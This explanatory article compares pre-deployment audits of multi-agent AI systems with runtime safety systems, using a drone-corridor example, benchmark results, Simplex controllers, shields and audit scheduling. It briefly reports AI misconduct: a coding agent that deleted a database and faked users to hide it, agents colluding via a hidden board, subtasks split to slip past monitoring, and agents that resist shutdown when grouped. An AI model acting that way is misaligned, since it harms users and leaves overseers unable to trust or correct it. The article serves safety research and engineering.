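# Auditing multi-agent AI systems before deployment, compared with monitoring them at runtime

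## Multi-agent systems, and why testing each agent is not enough

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that act in one environment and affect each other's results. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and observes what followed. Examples of multi-agent systems include robots that share a warehouse floor and language models that split a programming job. The links between agents distinguish such a system from several programs running side by side. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), a link is any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a software call, or a file that both agents read and write.

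Engineers build these systems in two main ways. One is to train the agents together by reinforcement learning. The agents try out actions, usually in a simulator, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high numerical score, called the reward. Robot teams are often built this way, and their agents learn to work together because they train together. The other way is to combine language models that a company has already trained, and that may never have practised together. A developer gives each model a role in plain words ("you review the code that the others write") and lets the models exchange text. In some designs, the models instead pass their internal states directly to each other. These are the numbers a model computes between input and output.

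### Four drones in a corridor

In a constructed example, four drones, A to D, inspect the walls of a tunnel for cracks. Partway along, the tunnel narrows to a corridor that only one drone can pass through at a time. Each drone's camera covers a few metres, and each drone can send the others short radio messages.

The drone example can illustrate most of the terms used in testing. A policy is the learned rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Drone A's policy might be to advance when it observes an empty corridor. A shared reward is one score that all the agents receive for their joint result, such as a point to every drone whenever any of them finishes a section of wall. A message is any signal from one agent to another, such as B's "entering from the east". The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, actions and results in one run, here a second-by-second log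 of the whole flight. White-box access means access to a model's internal values as well as its outputs, so that a tester can read the activity in A's neural network at the moment A brakes. A pass criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether a test run passes or fails. For example, a run could pass if there is no collision and no drone stands still for more than sixty seconds while there is work left to do.

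Now suppose that A and B have the same cautious policy: if another drone is near the corridor, wait until it has gone through. A tester flies A alone, and it gets through the corridor without trouble. The tester then sends a dummy drone through on a fixed path, and A waits for it to pass before following. B passes the same solo tests. On the first working day, A reaches the west end of the corridor just as B reaches the east end. Each waits for the other until their batteries run down. Engineers call this a deadlock, in which each party waits for something that only the other can provide.

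| | B advances | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A advances | collision | A passes, then B |
| A waits | B passes, then A | deadlock |

The dummy always advanced, so A's solo tests never reached the bottom right cell, and repeating them would not have changed that. Neither drone is faulty on its own. A's policy works perfectly with a partner that always goes first, but two drones that always go first collide. We can't tell whether the policy is safe without knowing what the other drone does.

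In symbols, each drone *i* picks an action *a*ᵢ from its own local observation *o*ᵢ, but the next state of the tunnel depends on the joint action (*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₄). If each drone can advance, wait or back up, there are 3⁴ = 81 joint actions at every moment. Testing the drones one at a time covers three actions for each of four drones, or twelve in all, each without the other three drones present.

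Real language models behave much like the drones. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested five models, all since superseded, on the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all grab the left fork at once, nobody can eat. When five copies of one model acted simultaneously, the share of runs ending in deadlock ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for a program that picked legal moves at random. When the copies took turns, three of the five models never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 still stalled in 60% of runs, largely because it chose to wait too often, which is nearly the same failure the drones had.

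In that experiment, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero when the copies could exchange three rounds of messages before acting, and also when the prompt told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. A single round of messages made almost no difference (87%). Each condition had only 20 or 30 runs, which is too few to rank the models, but a drop from 90% to zero is far too large to be chance. The model was the same throughout, and only the way its copies were set up to work together changed, which testing one copy alone does not examine.

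The puzzle also shows why a tester needs a pass criterion separate from the reward. In a follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) found that a team of Mistral-Small models earned a mean reward of 0.827 without producing one meal, because the reward included a bonus for avoiding deadlock. Checking only the final answer can also miss failures. In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) deliberately broke one team's rule for accepting evidence, for instance by counting two copies of the same news story as independent reports. The team still gave the right answer in 43 of 72 such runs, where only the internal records could show that the rule had failed.

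### Why safe members do not guarantee a safe group

The drone example illustrates a general claim whose best-known wording is from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in an earlier report from the same group at the Gradient Institute in Australia: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* attributes this to several structural causes. The number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents. Each agent sees only part of the situation, as A sees only its own end of the corridor. Agents are poor judges of how reliable their peers are, so they accept bad information. They keep adapting to one another, which can upset a previously stable pattern. An early mistake can also set the whole system on a course that becomes increasingly hard to leave.

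*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains that a group of agents can lack a safety property that all its members have, and can also have a dangerous property that none of them has. The review's clearest case is a hacking group that used Anthropic's model Claude for cyber espionage. The attackers had Claude split the campaign into subtasks that looked harmless and handed these to other Claude agents. Monitoring that judged each subtask separately missed the attack, because the harm came from the subtasks combined.

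That case involved a human attacker. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect without one in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave twelve business tasks to a single model and to a team made up of copies of it. Ten were consulting briefs modelled on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. The other two were software projects, one of which was a policy for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics, which for the consulting briefs meant adherence to Anthropic's published behaviour guidelines for Claude.

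Part of the gap arose because a lone model more often refused a brief outright. In a team, the agents that were willing to go on stopped emailing the one that refused. But refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap: on a seven-point ethics scale, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher alone than in a team with refusals counted, and 2.27 points higher without them. A language model did most of the grading, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings, but the human raters found the same gap. Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist, which is enough to show that solo tests do not suffice.

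Theory gives a sharper picture of when safety does carry over. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let humans correct it or switch it off. In their model an agent is unsure of the value *u* of an action. It can act at once, switch itself off (value zero), or wait for a human who will approve the action or switch the agent off. The agent is corrigible if waiting is worth at least as much to it as either alternative. When its belief about *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this holds exactly if

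|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β),

where β measures how erratically the human decides. In words, an agent defers as long as it is unsure enough of its own judgement and trusts the human's enough.

Whether two agents are corrigible together depends on the joint value of their actions. If that value is just the sum *u*₁ + *u*₂, the second agent's presence doesn't change the worth of the first agent's action. The pair is then corrigible if and only if each agent is, and testing them separately would be enough. The value is no longer additive once the two actions help or hinder each other, and Agrawal and colleagues find several cases in which two agents that would each accept shutdown alone stop deferring when they are together. They call the additive result "knife-edge". In the drone example, the value is not additive because advancing is worth a good deal if the other drone waits and is a disaster if it does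 not.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, using computability theory to prove that agents that are provably safe alone can produce unsafe behaviour in a group. Results like this establish that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

Solo tests are still useful, because every multi-agent system inherits the faults of its parts. But groups are not always worse than their members. Several agents that vote can correct one agent's mistake, as Reid and colleagues point out in their 2025 report. Larger groups can also do better than smaller ones. In the dining philosophers experiment, doubling the number of agents from five to ten cut Gemini's deadlocks from 90% to 10%. Solo results are therefore a poor guide to how a group will perform, and the group may do better or worse than they suggest. *Multi-Agent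 Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 survey of the field by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, found that developers were still testing AI systems in isolation. By Anderson's account, little had changed by August 2026, when the safety documents that AI companies publish with new models contained hardly any multi-agent tests.

### How groups fail

Hammond and colleagues classify group failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate, which gives the first three entries below. The last two entries describe how errors behave in a group, and the Gradient Institute's reports discuss them at length.

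- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to act together, as A and B do in the corridor.
- *Conflict*: agents with different goals work against each other, as when Anthropic gave Claude agents incompatible instructions for one codebase and they sabotaged one another.
- *Collusion*: agents cooperate where they should not, as OpenAI's agents did through a hidden message board during their attack on the company Hugging Face.
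- *Cascading error*: one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input and grows as it travels.
- *Correlated error*: several agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, training data or instructions.

Deadlock is a coordination failure, which happens when agents' choices don't fit together rather than when one agent acts badly alone. A cascade, by contrast, begins with one bad output. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. These three agents do their jobs correctly given their input. Testing the forecasting agent alone might catch the misreading, but it would not reveal that no downstream agent checks the number.

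Correlated error is harder to notice because it looks like agreement. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues cites a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If all four drones run the same vision model and it misses hairline cracks in wet concrete, four clean reports are little better evidence than one.

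The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that dynamics such as collusion and cascades cannot be predicted from single-agent evaluations. This is true of test scores, but group failures can still be foreseen in other ways. Reading the two drones' policies side by side would reveal the deadlock, as would a short test in which the drones fly at each other.

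### Audits before use, safety systems during use

A pre-deployment audit is a planned examination of a finished system on a test bench, before anyone uses the system. For the drones, it would mean flying all four together through a mock or simulated corridor and checking the traces against pass criteria set beforehand.

A runtime safety system monitors another system while it runs and can block, correct or stop it. In the tunnel, it might be a controller that detects two drones stopped at opposite ends of the corridor and orders one through.

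## The case for factory-style testing before deployment

Before a factory ships an electric motor, a technician runs it on a test bench at a set voltage and load and checks that its speed and temperature are within limits. A motor outside the limits goes back for repair. The case for pre-deployment audits is that a team of AI agents should be tested in a similar way before it does work that could hurt someone, though parts of this analogy hold better than others.

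### What a test bench for agents needs

The motor test has five parts: a specification, a controlled stimulus, a unit not yet in service, a pass criterion, and a record the factory keeps. Each has a counterpart in an audit of an agent team.

A motor's specification is a page of numbers. For each agent task, the specification in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) lists the goal, the available tools, the rules on which agents may use which tools and talk to each other, and the checkpoints a finished run must have reached. The agents see only the goal and their own tools. The test software hides the grading rules until the run is over, so the verdict does not depend on the agents' own account. Rules like "only the reviewer may merge code" fit this format well. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, points out that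 other goals do not. For example, "escalate appropriately" depends on the situation, and nobody can write it down completely as a relation between inputs and outputs.

Multi-agent systems also respond less consistently than a motor, which runs at the same speed each time it gets the same voltage. The same task can produce different runs, because language models choose their words partly at random and outside services don't always respond alike. Testers therefore have to decide how much variation is acceptable and repeat each test many times. A fault that occurs in one run out of a hundred has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of not appearing in a hundred runs.

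A multi-agent system is easier to keep out of service before it has been deployed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends running the complete workflow, with all its tools and data, in a staging environment that closely copies the real setting.

*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, says a test requirement should specify the claim, the method, the acceptance criterion, the workload, the exact version and how to treat uncertainty. It also warns that an average score can hide a small set of unacceptable errors. For example, a drone team that completes 99 flights and crashes on the hundredth scores 99%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for release criteria that match a system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its field and the range of things it can do.

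The record of an agent test is the trace, which is far fuller than the few readings from a motor test. In this respect, agents are arguably better suited to factory-style testing than motors.

### One representative or every unit

Factories run two kinds of bench test. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a type test as a test of one or more machines of a design to show that the design meets its specification (*type test*, 1996). It defines a routine test as a test of every machine during or after manufacture (*routine test*, 1996).

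A type test can find a bad design, while a routine test finds a defective unit of a sound design, such as a motor with a loose winding. For example, IEC's *Audio, video and information technology equipment* (2025) covers production-line electrical safety tests for manufacturing failures and poor tolerances in equipment whose design already complies with another standard.

An audit of agent software is a type test, which checks a design rather than each unit built from it. Copies of a program are identical, so there are no manufacturing defects, such as a loose winding, to look for in each one. If one copy of a drone control policy can deadlock, they all can. One audit therefore covers every copy, but any fault it misses is also in every copy.

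But the copies must match as whole systems, including their models, prompts, tools, permissions and stored memory. A company that gives an audited team one extra permission has changed the design. *AI-GRACE* calls for new evaluation when a system's actions or authority change. Robots still need routine tests, because drone C may have left the factory with a crooked camera. For the tunnel, a reasonable plan would be one thorough audit of the four-drone design and a short check of each new drone.

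A motor also stays the same after its test, apart from wear, whereas agents build up memories, suppliers update the models and tools, and the work itself changes. Mirto and colleagues call the result evidence decay, meaning that a claim that was true at release can become outdated even if the system never fails a release test. Without a rule for repeating it, an audit becomes less reliable every month. Only 14 of the 262 papers in their review deal mainly with evidence decay.

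### Where the analogy is weakest

The closest published comparison is with car testing. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, write that regulators want AI safety benchmarks to work like crash tests, but argue that the benchmarks can't. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 60, because engineers know from physics which factors matter and in which direction. No such theory exists for language models, so passing one test guarantees little about how a model will behave in a slightly different situation.

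To show how small a change can shift a safety score, researchers took 160 harmful requests from an existing safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing only details such as capital letters and formatting. They gave these to 11 language models, which produced 35,200 answers, and a twelfth model judged whether each answer was a refusal. For most of the 11 models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points across the 20 versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20. The models were small and are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the objection does not depend on the figures.

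This criticism applies most directly to benchmarks, which give a model a fixed list of questions and count the right answers. In an audit, testers can also change one factor at a time and measure the effect. They then start to learn which factors matter, which is the knowledge that Stanovsky and colleagues find missing. But they still can't extrapolate as a crash engineer can, so a deadlock test with four drones gives them little evidence about whether forty would deadlock.

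### Why some tests need a bench

Even an imperfect bench can do things that a live system can't, and the clearest case is finding out what caused what. Suppose drone A brakes just after B sends "entering from the east". The log can't show whether A braked because of the message or because its camera picked up B's lights. To find out, a tester needs runs from the same starting point with the message and without it. The effect of the message is

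Δ = E[*Y* | message delivered] − E[*Y* | message removed],

where *Y* is the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 for none) and E is the average over repeated runs. A flight in service contributes to only one of the two terms. To get the other, someone would have to take a warning away from a drone that may need it. Removing a whole agent is worse still, since the tunnel then has one inspector fewer.

Companies do run some causal tests in service. *ATLAS* (2026) describes how the Chinese delivery company Meituan tested versions of an assistant on 2,000 real customer requests, then ran an A/B test, which gives different customers different versions and compares the results. The same version did better in both tests. A/B testing is fine when the worse version only wastes a customer's time, but not when it could cause a collision. It also compares averages over many users rather than replaying a single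 run with one message removed.

Deep inspection of a model's internals also needs a test bench, because it takes a lot of computation. The Vector Institute, a research institute in Toronto, publishes a framework for interpreting agent systems called ATLIS. In the framework's chart, *Agentic Lifecycle & Integrated Interpretability Stack for Agentic Systems*, a live system gets only light probing of its most critical decision pathways. Full extraction of circuits, the groups of internal units that together carry out a computation, happens offline. The Vector Institute rates the computing load as low for continuous monitoring of behaviour and high for full circuit extraction. A drone that has to decide at once whether to brake can't wait for full circuit extraction. Unlike the impossibility of repeating a live flight, this limit may shrink as methods come to need less computation.

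The last step in the argument is that a fault found in testing before deployment harms nobody and can still be fixed at its source. Huo and colleagues hold that failures found in staging are "orders of magnitude cheaper to fix" than failures found in production. They give no measurement for this, but it is plausible that failures found in staging are cheaper to fix.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent at a Vietnamese bank that checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent ran in shadow mode, which normally means that a system works on real cases without its decisions taking effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches. A simulation then exposed the cause, a misconfigured rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank could correct the rule, whereas a runtime filter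 that relied on it would have missed the same names.

The drones' deadlock works the same way. A controller in the tunnel can order one drone through each time they get stuck, but this doesn't change their cautious policy, so they will get stuck again. In testing before deployment, an engineer can change the policy so that the eastern drone always goes first. A similar rule about who reaches for which fork removed the deadlocks in the dining philosophers experiment.

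Testing before deployment is harmless only if the test environment is isolated from live systems. Meituan's pre-release trial called tools through the company's production interfaces. When agents can place orders or delete files, testers need substitutes for the real tools.

### What aircraft, medical and car makers do

Tuan and Sanyal point out that other industries have long required structured verification of software before use, under DO-178C for aircraft, IEC 62304 for medical devices and ISO 26262 for cars. All three standards require more verification where a failure could do more harm, with five levels in DO-178C, three classes in IEC 62304 and four grades in ISO 26262. ISO 26262 also includes fault injection, in which testers cause a fault on purpose. Enterprise AI agents have no comparable standard.

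At the top level of DO-178C, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. If a drone's program has the rule "advance if the corridor is empty and the battery is full enough", the testers run it with both conditions true, then with only the first false, then with only the second false. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 such tests. This is the same idea as removing one message and holding the rest fixed.

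This precedent only partly applies to language models, because aircraft programmers write such conditions down for testers to count, and a language model contains no such list. Huo and colleagues find no accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and compared them with 125 legal requirements. Scenarios built from a formal description of each industry's rules reached 48.3% coverage, against 33.1% for scenarios built around invented customer types. The first method's lead over simply asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically reliable.

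These industries do not rely on testing alone. Mirto and colleagues note that European law also requires medical device makers to keep monitoring their products once they are on the market.

### The case for a runtime contract

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, August 2026) argues for putting most of the effort into runtime safeguards instead of testing before deployment. It argues that safety belongs in the harness, the software that connects a model to the outside world. The harness should block dangerous actions before they happen, for instance with permission rules, and should not accept a task as finished until there is proof beyond the agent's own claim. For example, an agent that says it has fixed a bug must also produce a passing run of the developer's tests.

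Their main evidence is a survey of 52 publicly reported incidents with AI agents and language models from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged that a working harness would have fully prevented 40 of the incidents and partly prevented 11. They attributed only one, involving Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to the model's own goals. In one of the best-known cases, a coding agent at the company Replit deleted a database during a code freeze and then created 4,000 fake users to hide it. A rule requiring human approval for any database deletion would have stopped this without anyone having to foresee the circumstances. This is an advantage over a test, which covers only the situations somebody thought to include.

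They also examined 12 public agent systems. Eleven record the output of the tools they use and nine record changes to files, but only two, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the benchmark OSWorld, document a gate that checks these records before accepting the work. Four more have a partial gate. The rest mostly leave the checking to the user.

Ng and colleagues criticize researchers for relying on training to make models safe, and estimate that papers on training outnumber papers on deployment by 8 to 12 times at three leading conferences. Their argument applies only partly to pre-deployment tests, which are different from training. They argue that no finite set of examples covers what millions of users will ask, and this is also true of a test suite. They also cite models that behave differently when they believe they are being watched, which is a problem for any pre-deployment test. But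 their demand for proof over self-report supports audits as much as runtime gates. In the bug-fixing example, the proof is a test run before anyone uses the code.

The incident survey doesn't show that runtime systems beat audits either. Ng and colleagues asked whether a harness could have prevented each incident but didn't ask the same about tests. A test with a staged code freeze might well have caught the Replit deletion. A list of public incidents also leaves out every fault that a test caught in time, so it can't measure what tests achieve. The survey's coding assumes that the harness layer works. Ng and colleagues present the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what would have happened in each case.

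Teams of agents can also fail without any agent taking a forbidden action. In the drones' deadlock, the drones are only waiting, which is always allowed, so a permission rule has nothing to block. A gate that requires proof would correctly reject the unfinished inspection, but the batteries would be flat by then. A designer can add a rule about two drones waiting at once, but only after learning that this can happen, and bench testing is a good way to learn it.

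Ng and colleagues argue mathematically that if monitors *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ each enforce one rule φ₁, …, φₙ, and no two watch the same kind of event, then running them together enforces all the rules. When monitors share events, the number of steps needed to check the combination can grow exponentially. Monitors in a team normally do share events, since a message from drone B to drone A matters to both, so the combined safeguards need testing too.

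### The case for interpretability across the lifecycle

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues raise a different objection, about timing. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that interpretability must run through a system's whole life and not serve "as a one-time audit". Their earlier paper, *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), had already argued that transparency can't remain an optional, after-the-fact diagnostic. Their ATLIS framework divides the work into five layers, from observable behaviour to internal circuits to coordination, and five stages, from pre-deployment to learning from incidents. Lightweight monitoring runs all the time, and an alarm triggers more intensive analysis.

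A hospital case illustrates the need for factory-style testing. A system's referrals to palliative care slowly drift because of how it weighs its memory and how one part hands over to the next. No single output looks wrong, so a method that explains single outputs would miss the drift. A test before release could also miss it if it takes months of patient cases to develop.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), also from the Vector Institute, provides experimental support. It tested feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. On ordinary one-step predictions, feature attribution ranked the inputs consistently (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match). It could not reliably diagnose why an agent's run had failed, but grading the trace against a list of criteria could. Agents had lost track of the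 current state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. These results are good evidence for studying whole runs instead of single outputs, but they don't show whether to do so before or after deployment, because test benches produce traces too.

Zhu and colleagues are right that a one-time audit is not enough, since evidence decay alone rules it out. But they object only to stopping after one audit, and ATLIS itself has a pre-deployment stage, with simulated and adversarial test scenarios and a map of failure-prone circuits.

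If anything, that stage requires too little of teams. Its coordination entry calls for developers to define how agents communicate, delegate and share resources, but the chart leaves checking those assumptions until the next stage, during the live roll-out. The general test scenarios might catch a deadlock earlier, but nothing in the coordination layer requires anyone to look for one. That may be acceptable for a hospital scheduling tool with a human watching, but two drones that will share a corridor should be tested together before they are deployed.

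Other work also favours both testing before release and monitoring at runtime. *Auditable Agents* (2026) concludes that no single point in time can supply everything needed to reconstruct what an agent did, check it against policy and assign responsibility. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats runtime assurance as a supplement to checks before release. It also finds that the many controlled tests in the literature are less conclusive about whether their results predict failures in operation, which is probably the biggest weakness in the case for testing before release. Meituan's matching results are encouraging, but they come from one company and one assistant.

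### Audit and runtime system compared

Before deployment, an auditor can read a run from end to end and then repeat it. In *AgentForesight* (2026), a model that audits teams of agents live sees only the run so far, and at every step it must either let the run continue or raise an alarm. Each live check also uses resources. *BRA-Audit* (2026) starts from a fixed budget for live checks and looks for the points in a team's work where they reduce the unchecked risk most.

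| | Pre-deployment audit | Runtime safety system |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Complete traces of repeated and deliberately altered runs, plus model internals where testers have white-box access | The current run up to this moment |
| Timing | Before use, and again after a change | During every run |
| Cost | High for each audit, nothing for each run afterwards | Lower for each check, but due on every run |
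| Power to act | Can lead to a redesign, tighter limits or rejection, but can't stop a live run | Can block, correct or stop a run, but leaves the faulty policy in place |
| Typical miss | A situation that nobody staged, or a change after the audit | A failure made up of steps that each look acceptable |

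## How runtime safety systems work and what they miss

A runtime safety system runs in a loop alongside the agents. It observes an event, adds it to the trace, checks the trace against a set of rules, and responds. It can let the run continue, block the action, roll the work back to an earlier point, or hand the decision to a person.

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes such a loop for teams of language-model agents but reports no experiments with it. Each trace entry records which agent acted, its role, the action, the result, the evidence behind the action, and the rules the step passed or failed. Some rules can be checked against the latest entry alone, such as a ban on one agent sending email, while others require the history, such as a rule that a verifier must have checked the data shortly before any action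 with outside effects. A mediator between the agents and the outside world then allows, rewrites or blocks the action. A rewrite might delete private data from a message or turn a payment into a request for human approval.

### One rule in the tunnel

For the four drones, an obvious rule is that there must never be two in the corridor. In temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events, the rule is

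□ ¬(*c*ᵢ ∧ *c*ⱼ) for every pair of drones *i* ≠ *j*,

where *c*ᵢ means that drone *i* is in the corridor, □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Four drones make six pairs, but the monitor can check them all by keeping one list of the drones inside.

| Event | List before the event | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks to enter from the west | empty | A would be alone | Continue, add A |
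| B asks to enter from the east | A | A and B would both be inside | Block, B waits |
| A reports that it has left | A | nobody inside | Continue, remove A |
| B asks again | empty | B would be alone | Continue, add B |
| B's position signal drops out | B | can't tell whether B has left | Hold the others, call the operator |

The monitor can prevent a violation only if the drones request permission before they enter. If they report their position only after crossing the line, the second row of the table records a violation that has already happened. The monitor could still roll back by ordering B to reverse out, provided the drones haven't collided. In software, rolling back means restoring files or discarding a draft, which works for anything that hasn't left the system.

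Two deadlocked drones obey this rule, since neither is in the corridor, so the monitor needs a second rule, one that checks progress. Paduraru and colleagues count the work that remains, for instance by adding up open subtasks, pending approvals and active retries, and flag a run when this count hasn't fallen for a set number of steps. In the tunnel, the count could be the number of wall sections left to inspect, and the limit could be sixty seconds. A much shorter limit would flag drones that are merely slow, and a much longer one would let deadlocked drones waste their batteries, so it makes sense to choose the limit from test data.

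### A simple controller that takes over

When a runtime safety system blocks an action, the agent may need another one to take, as a drone does in mid-air. The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller that performs well but has no guarantee, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it as a safe way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems.

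*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends Simplex for vehicles and robots that rely on large AI models. The safe controller can just brake, hover or abort instead of doing the AI's job, as long as engineers can prove that this keeps the machine safe under stated conditions. The guarantee then depends on the safe controller and the switch, so engineers don't have to verify the AI model itself.

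The switch has to happen while the safe controller can still help. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, call a state recoverable if the safe controller can keep the system safe from there onwards. For two robots approaching each other, the condition is

*d* − *v*² / (4*a*) ≥ *d*ₘᵢₙ,

where *d* is the distance between them, *v* is the speed at which they are closing, *a* is the hardest each can brake, and *d*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest gap allowed. Suppose drones A and B each fly at 2 m/s, so that *v* = 4, and each can brake at 2 m/s². They need 16/8 = 2 metres to stop. If the smallest allowed gap is 1 metre, the safe controller must take over before they are 3 metres apart. With a check every tenth of a second, the gap can shrink by 0.4 metres between checks, so the switch should happen at about 3.4 metres. The complex controller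 gets control back only once the robots are several steps' worth of margin away from danger, which prevents constant switching back and forth.

Mehmood and colleagues simulated a flock of 15 robots for 50 seconds. Under a standard flocking program, several robots came too close to each other before the flock settled at around 40 seconds. With a Simplex instance on every robot, no robots came too close, and the flock settled at around 18 seconds. On average, the robots spent only 2.47% of the time under the safe controller. In another simulation, Simplex kept a safe distance between four robots that would otherwise have been on a collision course.

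These are single runs. A mathematical proof that the team stays safe is better evidence, but it assumes that every robot uses the scheme, that the team starts in a recoverable state, and that each robot accurately senses its neighbours' positions and speeds. The proof also does not guarantee that the robots finish their task. If A and B meet inside the corridor and both safe controllers brake, the drones will hover facing each other until their batteries run out. A safe controller for this corridor would have to back one of them out.

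Simplex can also be too cautious. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the complex controller can operate only in states from which engineers can prove the safe controller will recover. If that set of states is small, the safe controller will often take over when nothing is wrong. The design is nonetheless spreading to teams of AI agents. *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations work, applies it across a hierarchy of learned agents, with validated algorithms as the backup and a rules engine as the switch.

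### Shielding one agent or a whole team

A shield leaves agents in control but filters their actions. Before the system runs, software uses a model of the environment to work out which actions are safe in each state. An action counts as safe only if the agents can still avoid a violation afterwards, whatever the environment does. During the run, the shield replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. Designers often use shields during training too, when agents try out bad actions to learn.

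*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extends shielding from single agents to teams. In its example, two robots stand next to each other in a row of cells. One chooses to stay and the other to move into the first robot's cell. The shield changes the second robot's move to "stay" and gives it a small penalty so that it learns. The shield corrects only unsafe combinations of actions, and changes as few robots' actions as possible.

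A single shield for the whole team has to account for joint actions, of which there are 81 for four drones and about 3.5 billion for twenty. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also divide the map among several shields, and robots join or leave a shield as they move. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a later refinement in which the shields of nearby agents merge and distant agents don't need to communicate. In the tunnel, one shield at the corridor would be enough to enforce the "never two" rule.

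A shared shield needs a working radio link, which may not be available in a tunnel. Each drone could have its own filter instead, but *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how this can fail. Drones A and B are safe if both wait or if only one enters. If A's filter allows only actions that are safe whatever B does, it must forbid A to enter, because B might enter too. B's filter must forbid B to enter for the same reason. Both drones therefore wait, which is the same deadlock that their cautious policies caused before.

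Their solution is a contract, which is a set of guarantees, one for each agent. If B's filter guarantees that B will wait, A's filter can let A through. Since each guarantee may depend on the others, software verifies each contract as a whole before the agents use it, and a learning algorithm then picks the verified contract that earns the team the most reward. For the tunnel, a contract might give each of the four drones its own minute in every four, and let it enter only if it can get through before that minute ends. Filters on individual agents can work well in simulation. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports zero collisions, with agents still reaching most of their targets.

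### BRA-Audit: where to check

A counter can enforce a rule such as "never two agents in the corridor", but it can't detect an invented claim in a research summary. Teams of language models therefore often use another language model as the auditor. Some monitors instead use probes, which read a model's internal activity. Auditing every message takes a lot of computation, while auditing only the final answer means reading a long trace and perhaps redoing most of the work.

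*BRA-Audit*, from August 2026, proposes a compromise. It represents the agent team's work as a graph in which each message or result points to the later ones that depend on it. An item's weight is the number of rounds since the auditor last checked its author, multiplied by the number of items it could affect, including itself. The unchecked exposure at any point is the sum of the weights of everything that has flowed into it since the last audit. The scheduler adds audits one at a time, each where it reduces total exposure the most, until the budget runs out.

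In a chain of four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and an editor), the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1 if the auditor last checked all of them one round ago. Auditing an agent reduces every later agent's exposure by the amount accumulated up to the audited agent.

| Audit placed at | Exposure so far | Later agents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Analyst | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 | 14 |
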